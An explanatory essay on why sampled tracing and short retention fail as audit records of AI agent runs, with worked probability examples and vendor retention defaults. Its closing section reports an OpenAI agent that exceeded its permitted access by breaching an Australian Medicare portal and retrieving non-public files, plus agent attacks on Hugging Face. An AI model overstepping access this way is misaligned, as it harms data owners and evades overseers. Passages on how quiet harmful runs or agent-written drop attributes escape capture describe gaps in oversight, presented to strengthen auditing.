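# Sampled telemetry and complete audit records: which can show what an AI agent did

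## What is the difference between a debugging trace and an audit record?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a database, edit a file, send a message or make a payment. Companies that run agents often record their work with tracing tools, which engineers built to find faults and delays in large software systems. These tools commonly keep only a fraction of the activity they observe, and delete even that after days or weeks. An audit record is meant to let somebody establish later what happened in a particular case, so it should keep every event of a stated class for a stated time and be protected against undetected changes. If an agent does harm and a company has only traces, an investigator who needs the record of that one run among millions may find that it was never kept or has been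 deleted. Companies can easily mistake good tracing for an audit record because the two can contain the same facts about the same step.

### The records of one agent run

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to tell a customer when her order will arrive. The agent's work on that request, from its first model call to its last, is one agent run. In the first call, the model receives the clerk's request and outputs a database query. The surrounding software runs the query and returns a delivery date. In the second call, the model receives the date and outputs an email and a call to the email tool, and the software sends the message. In the third call, the model receives the confirmation and outputs a reply to the clerk saying that the email has been sent. The run consists of three model calls and two tool calls, and the email is the only change it has made in the outside world.

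A tracing tool writes a span for each of these steps. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many tracing tools share, defines a span as a single unit of work with a name, times and other attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provide for one span around the whole invocation and define tool execution as a separate operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover the single model call, in which the model either responds or requests a tool. The clerk's request therefore yields six spans, one for the whole run and five inside it. All six share an identifier and together form the trace. Each inner span also carries its parent's identifier, so an engineer can redraw the run as a tree and see how long each branch took.

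The transcript is the full text of the run: the clerk's words, the model's outputs, the query, the rows that came back and the body of the email. A trace need not contain it. In OpenTelemetry's agent conventions, which still have the status "Development", the name of the operation is a required attribute, but the model's instructions and chat history are "Opt-In", so they enter the trace only if the operator chooses to include them. Otherwise, even with every span of the run, an engineer may well see that the agent queried a database and sent an email, that both calls succeeded and how long each took, but not what the email said. Researchers do not always distinguish a trace from a transcript. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, counts instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages between agents as parts of an "agent trace".

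### Why tracing grew up with sampling

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) makes the classic case for sampling. It describes Google's internal tracing system, which had by then been in production for more than two years. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer who saw that searches were slow could not tell which service was at fault and might not know which services had taken part. Dapper attached an identifier to the request, passed it from machine to machine, and later used it to join the spans. Earlier research systems such as Pinpoint and X-Trace had also used shared identifiers; the Google engineers added experience of running such a system at very large scale.

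Tracing every request on a web-search cluster raised average latency by 16.3 per cent, whereas tracing one request in 1,024 made no measurable difference. The first production version kept about one trace in 1,024. Even with sampling, Google's clusters produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, and users wanted traces to stay available for at least two weeks, so the team discarded a further share before it reached central storage. Because disk space was limited, Google had to balance how many traces it kept against how long it kept them.

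Sigelman and colleagues defended the loss by arguing that if a notable pattern of execution appears once in a busy service, "it will surface thousands of times", so a captured instance can stand for all the others. This fits well with how people used Dapper. A typical user picked a service and a time window, looked at the distribution of latencies, and opened any one of the slow traces. The team found that a few example traces were usually enough to find the cause of even a catastrophic failure.

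OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* applies the same reasoning in its current guidance. Most requests in a typical system succeed at acceptable speed, it explains, and in high-volume systems a sample of 1 per cent or less commonly represents the rest very accurately. Suppose that a service handles 100,000 requests a day, that 2 per cent of them time out, and that the tracing tool keeps a random 1 per cent. The 1,000 stored traces will contain about 20 timeouts, and the estimated failure rate will have a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points (the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000). The engineer learns that roughly one request in fifty fails and has about twenty examples in which to look for the reason. She has little need for traces of the other 1,980 or so timeouts, which the tool did not keep.

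Sampled traces can fall short even for debugging. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) separates the analysis of common cases from the troubleshooting of rare ones, where a developer may know from an error report that a request failed but have no trace of it. If a tool decides at random whether to trace a request when it begins, the chance of having a trace of a given failure equals the sampling rate. The paper gives a default rate of 0.1 per cent for Jaeger, an open-source tracing tool. Google's Dapper team had already found that low sampling rates could miss important events in services with little traffic. A service with only dozens of requests a second could handle the load of tracing them all, so Google was moving to sampling rates that rise as traffic falls.

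### What an investigator needs instead

An auditor starts with a single case. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines an *audit trail* as a chronological record sufficient for somebody to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from its inception to its result. Its *audit log* entry includes a shorter definition, a record that provides "documentary evidence of specific events". Both definitions are about particular operations, and sufficiency is a demanding standard. Engineers use debugging traces to find out what tends to go wrong, so losing one trace makes their findings only slightly less precise. An investigator uses an audit record to establish what happened in a particular case, and records of other runs can't replace it if it is missing.

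A debugging trace and an audit record differ mainly in what the operator promises to record and keep, rather than in the software. The same spans could serve as an audit record if the operator kept all of them, with the right fields, for long enough and with protection against alteration. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data, unless the operator can send the unsampled spans to cheap storage. Ordinary tracing can still help with oversight. The Dapper paper reports that traces helped check whether applications used proper authentication and encryption, although the system wasn't designed for this. A sample can be enough for such a check because it concerns how a system usually behaves.

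*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the clerk's email. A company's agent looks up customer records, calls an outside service, and then writes and sends an email in a staff member's name. A day later the recipient complains that the email contained confidential information. The company has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper argues that observability (being able to understand a running system from the data it emits) is not enough for this, because a dashboard can record prompts and tool names but still lack the approvals, the caller's identity and any guarantee that nobody has edited the entries. This argument is sound, but it covers only missing fields and missing protection, which a company can add to its tracing. Those additions don't help when sampling leaves out a run, because the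 tool never stored it.

Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of the needed fields that survive for each recorded action. Nian and colleagues, who define both as formal measures, give the example of a log that shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the returned data. Such a log can have perfect coverage and still leave an investigator unable to say what the agent took. Dapper had low fidelity by design. It stored the names of the procedures that programs called but left out the contents of those calls, because they might include data that engineers working on performance should not see.

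How long a record is kept matters as much as what it contains. The retention period is how long an operator keeps a record before deleting it. The discovery delay is the time between a harmful action and the moment somebody starts looking for its record. A slow search page becomes apparent within minutes, so two weeks of traces were enough for Dapper's users. But if an agent sends someone's data to the wrong address, that person may find out much later, from a third party, or never.

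An investigator ultimately needs attribution, which means establishing which agent run took an action and on whose instruction. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, one agent delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. If the log holds only the second agent's call, the investigator knows which agent made the request but not where the task came from. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, explain that developers need detailed step-by-step histories and error reports, while auditors need to know where information came from, which permissions applied and which version of a policy was in force, and a trace can record a tool call without the policy version that allowed it. They also caution that a log can be evidence in a procedure for holding somebody to account but cannot replace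 the procedure. Even after an investigator establishes that a particular run exported a file at a clerk's request, someone must still decide whether the clerk, the company or the maker of the model should answer for it, although it is hard to see how anyone could decide that fairly without attribution.

### An invented case

In this fictional example, a company makes 100,000 agent runs a day. In one run, the agent uses a valid credential to export a table of customer data. The database accepts the call, and the export finishes without an error in a normal amount of time. Forty days later, a customer complains because their details have turned up somewhere they shouldn't be. The company's tracing tool keeps a random 1 per cent of runs for 14 days.

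This arrangement works well for the engineers. They get 1,000 new traces a day and have about 14,000 in store, which is plenty for finding out which tools are slow and which prompts lead to errors. It works much less well for the investigator. The export's trace had a one in a hundred chance of being stored, and if it was, the tool deleted it 26 days before the complaint. The database may have a log that shows the export and the credential, but if thousands of runs share that credential, the log will not show which run made the call or who asked for it. A rule that saves failed or slow runs would not have helped, because nothing in this run looked like a fault.

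The company has real reasons to sample, even though a hundred thousand runs a day is little more than one a second. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at a thousand traces a second, and suggests that operators with volumes as low as the company's may want to avoid it. But that advice concerns small traces. Dapper's spans averaged 426 bytes each, while an agent run that includes its prompts, retrieved documents and tool results can be very much larger. That text may also contain personal data that the company would rather not store.

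People disagree about which of three things such a company should do instead. It could sample more selectively, keeping the few runs most likely to matter. Zhang and colleagues try to do this by holding trace data briefly on each machine and collecting it when software detects a symptom. It could keep every span and transcript, paying for the storage and accepting the risk of holding so much sensitive text. Or it could keep a short entry for each action that affects the outside world and full text for selected runs only, which is close to the selective recording that Nian and colleagues favour.

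## How do sampling methods decide which agent runs to keep?

Sampling methods differ in when the software chooses which runs to keep. In head sampling, it chooses as a run starts, before anyone knows how the run will go. In tail sampling, it waits until the run's spans have come in and checks them for errors and delays. In retroactive sampling, it holds all the data briefly on the machines that did the work and saves a run only if something goes wrong. A harmful run has the same chance of capture as any other under head sampling, but under the other two methods its chance depends heavily on whether the harm looks like a malfunction. An investigator's chance of finding the trace can be lower than its chance of capture, because the operator may delete it before anyone looks for it.

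### Head sampling

When a request arrives, the tracing software gives it an identifier, usually a long random number, and can use that number to decide whether to keep the trace. For example, to keep 1 per cent of traces, the software can reduce the identifier to a number between 0 and 9,999 and keep the trace if the result is below 100. It records the decision in a marker called the sampled flag. Zhang and colleagues describe how the application passes the identifier and the flag along with every call to another service, and how each service produces trace data only if the flag is set. Because later services follow the first decision, the operator gets either the whole trace or nothing.

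Because the identifier is random, each run's chance of being kept equals the sampling rate, p. Zhang and colleagues report that some production systems sample as few as 0.001 per cent of requests. At that rate, a company with 100,000 agent runs a day would keep about one of them.

Sampling is more likely to catch a harm that recurs across runs. If k runs do the same harm and the software keeps each one independently with probability p, it misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so it keeps at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

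| Harmful runs (k) | Chance of keeping at least one, p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65% |
| 69 | 6.7% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 299 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |

At a sampling rate of 1 per cent, an agent has to misdirect 69 emails before the company has an even chance of having kept the trace of at least one. That trace may be enough for an engineer, but if a recipient complains about a particular email, the chance that the company kept its trace is still 1 per cent.

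A company is much less likely to keep a complete record when several agents cooperate and the software samples their traces separately. For example, one agent might read a document, a second write a program from it and a third publish the program. If each agent passes the identifier and the flag to the next, one sampling decision covers all three, and the company keeps the whole chain with probability p. But if the identifier gets lost, perhaps because the agents exchange messages through another company's service, each agent starts a new trace with its own random number. The company then keeps all three traces with probability p³, which is one in a million if p is 1 per cent. The chance of keeping at least one rises to about 3 per cent, so an investigator is slightly more likely to find a fragment but far less likely to find out where the task came from. Zhang and colleagues describe the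 same difficulty with queues, where several earlier requests may slow a later one and a tool that samples each request independently will almost never have traces of them all.

### Tail sampling

In tail sampling, every service records every span and sends it to a collector, a program that gathers spans from many machines. The collector groups the spans into traces by identifier, holds them in memory for a set time, and then applies the operator's rules to each trace. It sends the traces that the rules select to storage and discards the others. In one OpenTelemetry example, two rules keep every trace that contains an error and a random 25 per cent of the rest.

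pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) documents the component of the OpenTelemetry Collector that does this work. Its rules can select a trace by its duration, its error status, the number of its spans or the value of a named attribute, as well as at random. The component keeps a trace if at least one rule selects it, unless a "drop" rule also matches, in which case the component discards it.

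Let d be the chance that at least one rule fires on a harmful run, and b the baseline rate at which the collector randomly keeps traces that match no rule. The chance of keeping the harmful run is then d + (1 − d)b. If d is 20 per cent and b is 1 per cent, that chance is 20.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under head sampling at the baseline rate. With the 25 per cent baseline in OpenTelemetry's example, it rises to 40 per cent. If no rule ever fires on the harm, d is zero and the chance is just b, so the company pays to collect every span but is no more likely to keep the run than with head sampling at the same rate.

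Rules about errors and delays are likely to give a low d for many of the harms that people worry about with agents. The invented export of the customer table, for example, would trigger no such rule, because the software worked and the spans don't record whether the clerk had any right to the table. A mail server records an email to the wrong person as delivered. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page can make the same tool calls, with the same status codes, as one that follows its user. The 20 per cent above is only an illustration, and for harms like these the true figure could be close to zero.

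An operator can do much better by writing rules about actions. A rule that keeps every trace in which the agent calls the export tool brings d to 100 per cent for exports, even when they run smoothly. This works if the operator has foreseen which tools can do harm and the spans name the tool. The rule can also select many traces. If one run in twenty exports something, the invented company would keep 5,000 traces a day for this rule alone. But it would have a nearly complete record of one class of action, which is what an auditor wants.

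The documentation also includes a worked example of a drop rule that excludes any trace with a certain attribute, even if the trace contains an error. Operators need such rules to filter out health checks and other noise. With agents, these rules carry a risk because a bug or an intruder in the agent's own process can keep the run out of storage if that process can write the attribute.

#### Runs that outlast the buffer

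According to OpenTelemetry, it is hard to predict when a trace is finished, because a new span can always arrive. Operators therefore set how long the collector waits before it decides. In version 0.152.0 of the component, published in May 2026, the default is 30 seconds, and the collector keeps at most 50,000 traces in memory. Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail sampling*, which documents a version of the same component in Grafana's own software, also lists 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is plenty for a web request, but an agent run can last for hours.

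Suppose a run starts at 9:00 and fails with an error at 9:40 while exporting a table. At about 9:00:30, the collector applies its rules to the few model calls and tool calls that have arrived, finds no error, and discards them. How it handles the error span forty minutes later depends on how busy the system is.

The collector keeps its decision for as long as the trace is among the latest 50,000, and applies it to any late spans. The invented company takes twelve hours to start 50,000 runs, so the decision made at 9:00:30 still applies to the error at 9:40, and the collector discards the error without checking it against the error rule. In a system with 1,000 new traces a second, the collector would delete the decision after 50 seconds. It would then treat the late spans as a new trace, wait another 30 seconds and apply the rules again. The error would now match the rule, but the collector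 would store only the end of the run, without the clerk's request or the steps that led to the export. An operator can turn on caches that keep decisions for longer, which are off by default according to pkg.go.dev. They help to keep the rest of a run that the collector has already chosen, but they can't restore discarded spans.

Operators can also lengthen the wait, but this takes more memory. Elastic, a company that sells search and monitoring software, contributed two changes to the component to make longer waits easier. One lets the collector apply rules to each batch of spans on arrival, so it can release some traces early, and the other moves the waiting traces from memory to disk. In Elastic's own benchmark, two collectors each waited five minutes before deciding. The one with both changes needed at most 443 MiB of memory, compared with 916 MiB for the other, but used about twice as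 much processor time. Both changes are at an early stage.

A two-hour wait might be feasible for an agent service. At 100,000 runs a day, the collector would hold about 8,300 runs at a time, far below the default limit. Trace size is the more likely obstacle. The component has a setting for maximum trace size and immediately discards any trace that exceeds it. An operator who sets this limit to protect the collector may lose the longest and most complicated agent runs first. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor*, a data sheet for the component, lists counters for traces dropped because they were too large or because memory ran out before the wait ended. These counters show how many traces are missing, but not which ones.

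#### What happens under load

Tail sampling can lose traces even when its rules correctly identify which ones to keep. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of 93 services modelled on traces from Alibaba. They picked 1 per cent of requests at random as "edge cases" and attached an attribute that the collector's rule matched, which fixed d at 100 per cent. At 1,000 requests a second, the collector captured almost all of the edge cases. At 2,000 it captured 71 per cent of them as complete traces, and at 3,000 only 28 per cent. The collector could not take in spans quickly enough, so the services' queues filled up and the services dropped spans, leaving traces incomplete. At the highest load, tail sampling captured fewer complete edge cases a second than head sampling at 1 per cent.

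The formula therefore needs another factor, c, for the chance that the trace reaches the collector whole and in time for the decision. The chance of capture becomes c × [d + (1 − d)b]. With c at 28 per cent, the earlier 20.8 per cent falls to 5.8 per cent. The paper is from 2022 and the collector has changed since, so the exact loads are dated. A company that starts about one agent run a second is also far below those loads, although each run may make many calls and carry much more text than a web request. Even so, an operator can't work out the capture rate from the sampling rules alone.

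The baseline rate can also mislead when a company samples in two places. For example, the agent's software might keep 10 per cent of traces, and a central collector might keep 10 per cent of what it receives. If both compute the same number from the identifier, every trace that passes the first test also passes the second, and the company keeps 10 per cent. If the collector scrambles the identifier differently, the two choices are independent and the company keeps 1 per cent. The documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a setting for this, called a hash salt, which an investigator is unlikely to think to ask about.

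OpenTelemetry warns that a storage system that doesn't know the sampling rate will compute wrong totals. Newer software can write the rate into the stored trace. The standard component has had an experimental option for this since version 0.154.0. OpenTelemetry's *Adaptive Tail Sampling Processor*, which describes a separate component still in alpha, lists the same feature. An analyst can then count a trace kept at 1 per cent as about a hundred similar traces. This gives better estimates of how often something happens, but the other runs remain unrecorded.

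### Retroactive sampling

Zhang and colleagues built Hindsight to avoid the overhead of tail sampling. They observed that producing trace data in a machine's own memory uses few resources, while sending it over the network and processing it centrally uses many. Hindsight therefore produces trace data for every request but sends almost none of it. They compare it to a car's dashboard camera, which saves recent footage when it detects a jolt.

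Each application writes its trace data into a fixed pool of memory on its own machine, where a small helper program indexes the data by trace identifier. A request leaves a "breadcrumb" at each machine it reaches, which is the address of the previous machine. The developer also adds triggers to the application, which are pieces of code that fire on symptoms such as an exception, an unusually long delay or a rare type of call. When a trigger fires, the local helper program sends the trace identifier to a central coordinator, which follows the breadcrumbs to every machine that handled the request. Each machine sets aside its part of the trace and sends it to storage. If no trigger fires, the data stays in memory until the helper program needs the space and deletes the trace that has gone longest without new data.

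The paper calls the time between writing the data and overwriting it the event horizon. A trigger that fires after the data is overwritten can't recover it. The paper argues that a horizon of tens of seconds should be enough, because software usually detects a symptom within seconds or milliseconds. It estimates that the default pool of 1 GB gives a horizon of about a minute. In a test at maximum load, with applications producing 330 MB of trace data a second, the horizon was 5.2 seconds. With a pool of only 100 MB, Hindsight recovered over 90 per cent of traces when the trigger fired within 3 seconds, but fewer than 20 per cent when it fired after 6.4 seconds.

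Within those limits, Hindsight captured 99 to 100 per cent of the edge cases at every load on the 93-service benchmark. It reduced peak throughput, the most requests the system could handle, by less than 3.5 per cent. It used at most 2.6 MB a second of network capacity, compared with up to 78 MB for tail sampling. In a smaller test with two services that did no other work, Hindsight reduced peak throughput by 0.9 per cent and tail sampling reduced it by 41.7 per cent.

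The capture rate of 99 to 100 per cent measures how reliably Hindsight collects a trace once a trigger fires, not how well triggers detect trouble, because the benchmark in that experiment chose the edge cases itself and fired the trigger for each one. Other experiments used real triggers, but on faults that are easy to detect. These were exceptions injected into a social-network application, delays of 20 to 30 milliseconds added to a tenth of its requests, and a brief overload of a queue in a file system.

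If a trigger has chance s of firing on the harmful run before the data disappears, and the company also keeps a random share b of all runs, which Hindsight allows, the chance of capturing the harmful run is roughly s + (1 − s)b. The formula for tail sampling has the same form, and both methods have the same weakness when a harmful action looks normal. For the exported customer table, no trigger fires on the day, and the complaint arrives 40 days later, after the data has disappeared, so s is zero. Extending a one-minute horizon to 40 days at the same data rate would take about 58 TB of memory per traced process instead of 1 GB. An agent service may fill its memory much more slowly than the benchmark did, so its horizon could be hours, but a customer's complaint usually takes longer than that, and a company that wanted to cover such delays would in effect have to store everything.

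Long runs are a problem here too. Hindsight discards the least recently active traces first, so a machine on which the agent keeps working will tend to keep its part of the trace. But a database server that the agent called once, in the first minute, may overwrite its part long before a trigger fires in the third hour. Zhang and colleagues note that the machine with the shortest horizon sets the limit for the whole trace, because a trace with a missing part is of little use for debugging. An incomplete trace might still help an investigator, since it could show which run made the export.

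Hindsight has two features that could be more useful for agents than for ordinary software. First, a trigger can collect several traces at once, including those of other requests that recently passed through the same queue. In the file-system test, Hindsight recovered both the slow request that revealed a delay and the resource-intensive requests that had caused it. A company could use the same mechanism to save the runs of several cooperating agents when one of them behaves suspiciously. Second, developers can write their own triggers, such as one that calls a second model to check the agent's actions as they happen and fires when something looks wrong. Such a trigger could catch an export that returned a success code, if the second model flagged the problem before Hindsight overwrote the trace data.

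### What newer samplers look for

Research on sampling has since concentrated on choosing better traces for diagnosing faults. In *Gleaner*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) show a trace that took a normal amount of time and ended in success, although one of its steps had logged a serious configuration error. An ordinary tail-sampling rule based only on status and duration would discard it. Their sampler, Gleaner, also reads the log messages attached to each span.

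Gleaner gives each trace an anomaly score. In the paper's settings, a span with an error status adds 5 points, an error message in the log adds 2 and a warning adds 1. A trace also gets extra points if it takes much longer than usual for its type of request. Gleaner also reduces each trace to the set of pairs of events that follow one another, and uses these sets to choose traces that differ from each other. When a monitoring system raises an alarm about part of the application, Gleaner gives that part a larger share of the storage budget, up to a cap.

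Yang and colleagues tested Gleaner on an open-source train-booking system into which they injected 161 faults of 16 types, including network delays and overloaded processors. The test produced about 1.47 million traces. They then gave the traces Gleaner selected to programs that try to identify the cause of a fault automatically. With 1 per cent of the traces, one program, ShapleyIQ, ranked the true cause first in 56 per cent of cases, against 27 per cent with the next-best sampler. With all the traces, it did so in 41 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that good sampling can strengthen the signal as well as save space.

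This concerns a program that compares many traces and works less well when many of them are repetitive. It doesn't count against keeping complete records, because anyone who has one can still select 1 per cent of it before running such a program.

Gleaner's preference for variety could help catch harms that cause no errors if the harmful run takes an unusual series of steps, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would help much. To recognise log messages of the same kind, Gleaner strips out the parts that vary, such as names and numbers, so an export of a public price list and an export of the customer table could look identical. Unusual runs may also be too common for rarity to be a good guide. Even the train-booking system produced 285,059 distinct patterns in 1.47 million traces, about one for every five, so a 1 per cent sample could include at most about 5 per cent of the patterns.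 Agents choose their own steps, so their runs may well vary more.

In *Trace Sampling 2.0*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose keeping part of every trace instead of a few whole traces. They cite earlier industrial research in which up to 27 per cent of engineers' searches for a trace failed because the sampler had discarded it. Their system, Autoscope, analyses the application's source code to find function calls that always occur together. If the code always calls function B after function A, a stored span for A is enough to infer that B ran. Autoscope keeps at least one span from each group of these calls and prioritises spans with unusual durations.

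On two open-source test systems with injected faults, Autoscope reduced the size of the traces by 81.2 per cent and kept 98.1 per cent of the faulty spans. Samplers that kept or discarded whole traces retained 85.6 to 92.3 per cent of the faulty spans with the same share of data, and random sampling retained 20 per cent. The faults included slow networks, overloaded processors and errors in the code, and about 4 per cent of the roughly 45,000 traces were related to them.

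Span-level sampling is closer to what an investigator needs because every run leaves at least some record. It gives up fidelity to preserve coverage. But inferring the dropped spans from source code works badly for agents. In ordinary software the code determines which call comes next, but in an agent the model often does, so analyzing the source code can't show that the model chose to send an email. An operator would have to keep the span of every tool call that the model chose. Autoscope also fills in missing durations from historical averages when it reconstructs a trace. That is reasonable for finding a slow service, but an investigator using the trace as an audit record would have to be able to tell those estimates from measurements.

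Both evaluations use injected faults, and neither tests a harmful action that succeeds at normal speed while the software works as intended. Their capture rates therefore can't be used as d to estimate whether a sampler would have kept the customer export.

A company could try to raise d for such actions by giving each run a risk score. A monitoring model could write the score into the trace, and the OpenTelemetry Collector can keep every trace in which a numerical attribute exceeds a chosen value. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor flags 60 per cent of harmful runs and 2 per cent of harmless ones, and that the company keeps all flagged runs and a random 1 per cent of the others. It would capture 60.4 per cent of the harmful runs and store about 3,000 traces a day. Plain head sampling would capture 1 per cent of the harmful runs and store 1,000 traces a day. The monitor would need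 information about what the agent did, so the spans would have to carry more than tool names and status codes, or the monitor would have to read the transcript.

The random share is worth keeping even if the monitor is good. When Yang and colleagues made Gleaner select by anomaly score alone, a 1 per cent sample included traces from only 18 per cent of the application's entry points, whereas a random sample of the same size covered 70 per cent. A company that selected agent runs only by risk score could have almost no record of the parts of its business that the monitor rated low-risk.

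## Would the record still exist when someone looks, and what does an empty search prove?

After a tracing tool has captured a harmful run, the record still has to last until somebody looks for it. The survival probability therefore has two factors:

survival probability = capture probability × P(discovery delay ≤ retention period)

In the invented case, the second factor is zero because the company keeps records for 14 days and the investigator looks after 40. Even if the company had captured every run, at a hundred times the volume of its 1 per cent sample, the investigator would still have found nothing.

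A company can't know in advance how long a harm will take to discover, so it has to plan for a range of delays. An exponential distribution is a simple way to describe them if many harms come to light within days and a few take months. With a mean delay of 30 days, the chance that a harm is discovered within T days is 1 − e^(−T/30). If the company keeps records for 14 days, that chance is 37 per cent, so even if it records everything, it loses 63 per cent of the records it will need. If it captures only 20.8 per cent of harmful runs, as in the tail-sampling example, the chance that the record of a harmful run still exists at discovery is 7.8 per cent. With head sampling at 1 per cent, it is 0.4 per cent. The company would have to keep records for 90 days for 95 per cent of those captured to last until discovery, and for 138 days for 99 per cent to last.

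These figures depend on the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. If every harm took exactly 30 days to discover, perhaps because customers notice it on a monthly statement, 14-day retention would save no records and 30-day retention would save them all.

Multiplying the two factors also assumes that capture and delay are unrelated, and they probably aren't. A run that crashes is likely to match a tail-sampling rule and to draw a complaint the same day, whereas a run that quietly exports a table does neither. For example, half of a company's harmful runs might be loud, so that the tool captures them all and staff notice them within two weeks. The other half might be quiet, with 1 per cent captured and a mean delay of 60 days before staff notice. With 14-day retention, about half of all the records would still exist when staff look, but almost all of those would come from loud runs.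 The chance of finding a record of a quiet run would be about 0.2 per cent.

A company can't easily learn from its own history how long incidents take to come to light. If it keeps traces for 14 days, it can document the incidents discovered within that time but has little evidence of the rest, so its solved cases will make 14 days look long enough.

### How long tracing services keep traces

Many operators never choose a retention period, so their provider's default applies. LangSmith, LangChain's tracing service for agents, keeps new traces for 14 days by default. According to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?*, LangSmith deletes the inputs and outputs within a day after this period ends, and its support staff cannot restore them. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists a default of 15 days for traces of agents in production, and up to 90 days on other plans. Splunk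 keeps raw traces for 8 days by default and 30 at most.

The large cloud companies tend to keep traces somewhat longer. Amazon Web Services keeps traces in its X-Ray service for 30 days. A sample response in Google Cloud's *List trace buckets and manage datasets* shows the same period for the storage container that holds traces, and users can't modify these containers, according to Google Cloud's *Trace storage overview*. Microsoft's Application Insights keeps requests and traces for 90 days at no charge, and customers can extend this to up to 12 years, according to *Manage data retention in a Log Analytics workspace*.

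Langfuse's *Data Retention* describes the opposite default for another agent tracing tool, which deletes nothing automatically unless the customer sets a policy. However, its cloud plans let customers view only the last 30 days of data on the Hobby plan, 90 days on Core and three years on the two higher plans. An investigator on the Hobby plan might therefore be unable to open a 40-day-old trace that Langfuse still holds.

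The table applies the exponential distribution with a 30-day mean to each default, assuming the tool captured the run.

| Service | Default retention of traces | Chance that the record lasts until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Splunk | 8 days | 23% |
| LangChain's LangSmith | 14 days | 37% |
| Datadog, agent traces | 15 days | 39% |
| Amazon Web Services X-Ray | 30 days | 63% |
| Google Cloud Trace | 30 days | 63% |
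| Microsoft Application Insights | 90 days | 95% |
| Langfuse | No automatic deletion | 100%, but 63% viewable on the Hobby plan |

#### Traces that get a longer life

LangSmith also has an extended tier, which used to keep traces for 400 days. LangChain's *Data retention* gives a maximum of 180 days for new traces in its hosted service from 14 September 2026. A trace moves to this tier if an automation rule matches it or an automatic evaluator scores it, provided the customer has left the extension on for that rule or evaluator. It also moves if a program attaches feedback and explicitly requests the extension. Customers can instead make the extended tier the default for a whole project.

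Some human actions no longer extend a trace's retention. In December 2025, LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?* listed any feedback, human or automated, as a trigger, along with adding a trace to a queue for human review. Under the current rules, feedback and notes that a person enters in LangSmith's own interface do not change the retention period, and adding a trace to a review queue does not change it by default. An employee who flags a suspicious run and assumes that LangSmith will keep it for months may find it gone after two weeks.

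The two retention tiers amount to a second round of sampling. LangChain justifies keeping upgraded traces longer by calling them "fundamentally more interesting than other traces", but something has to trigger the upgrade within a trace's first 14 days. Let u be the chance that a harmful run's trace is upgraded in time. The chance that a captured record lasts until discovery is then P(delay ≤ 14) + u × P(14 < delay ≤ 180). This is 37 per cent if u is zero and about 50 per cent if u is 20 per cent. As with tail sampling, u would be close to zero for the quiet export unless the operator wrote a rule about the export tool. Even with such a rule, if the company has capped its extended traces to control costs, LangSmith blocks the rule from extending more once the company reaches its monthly cap.

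Datadog and Splunk keep some traces longer if someone has viewed them. Datadog keeps viewed traces from its general application-monitoring product for as long as the customer has an account, and Splunk keeps them for up to 13 months. Engineers mostly open traces of slow or failed requests, so these rules are unlikely to preserve the trace of a harmful run that finished without errors or delays.

LangSmith keeps metadata longer than traces, and its monitoring graphs stay accurate after the traces behind them have expired. Months later, the company can still see how many runs it had on the day of the export, but it can no longer read any of them.

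Services also differ in how a company can keep existing records after the first sign of trouble. In Microsoft's service, a longer retention period applies at once to everything not yet deleted, and if somebody shortens the period by mistake, Microsoft waits 30 days before removing the data. In LangSmith, a change to a project's default retention period applies only to new traces. Before the old ones expire, the company would have to export them or copy them into a dataset, which LangSmith keeps indefinitely. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping logs, while privacy laws may require a company to delete personal data it no longer needs.

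### How long discovery took in 2026

On 18 June 2026 (early morning on 19 June in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions and retrieved public and non-public files.

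TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to 11 August, 54 days after it happened. The tabled documents fit this date, since they show OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, Australian time. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. Treating the date of public disclosure as the date of discovery would overstate how long OpenAI took to discover the breach by more than six weeks.

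OpenAI found the breach in its own records. It told ITPro that its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July had prompted a broader review of agent activity (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Information Age describes a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The portal's owner had not noticed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would investigate why its own systems had missed it. The article also quotes the Australian prime minister's complaint about the late notification. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

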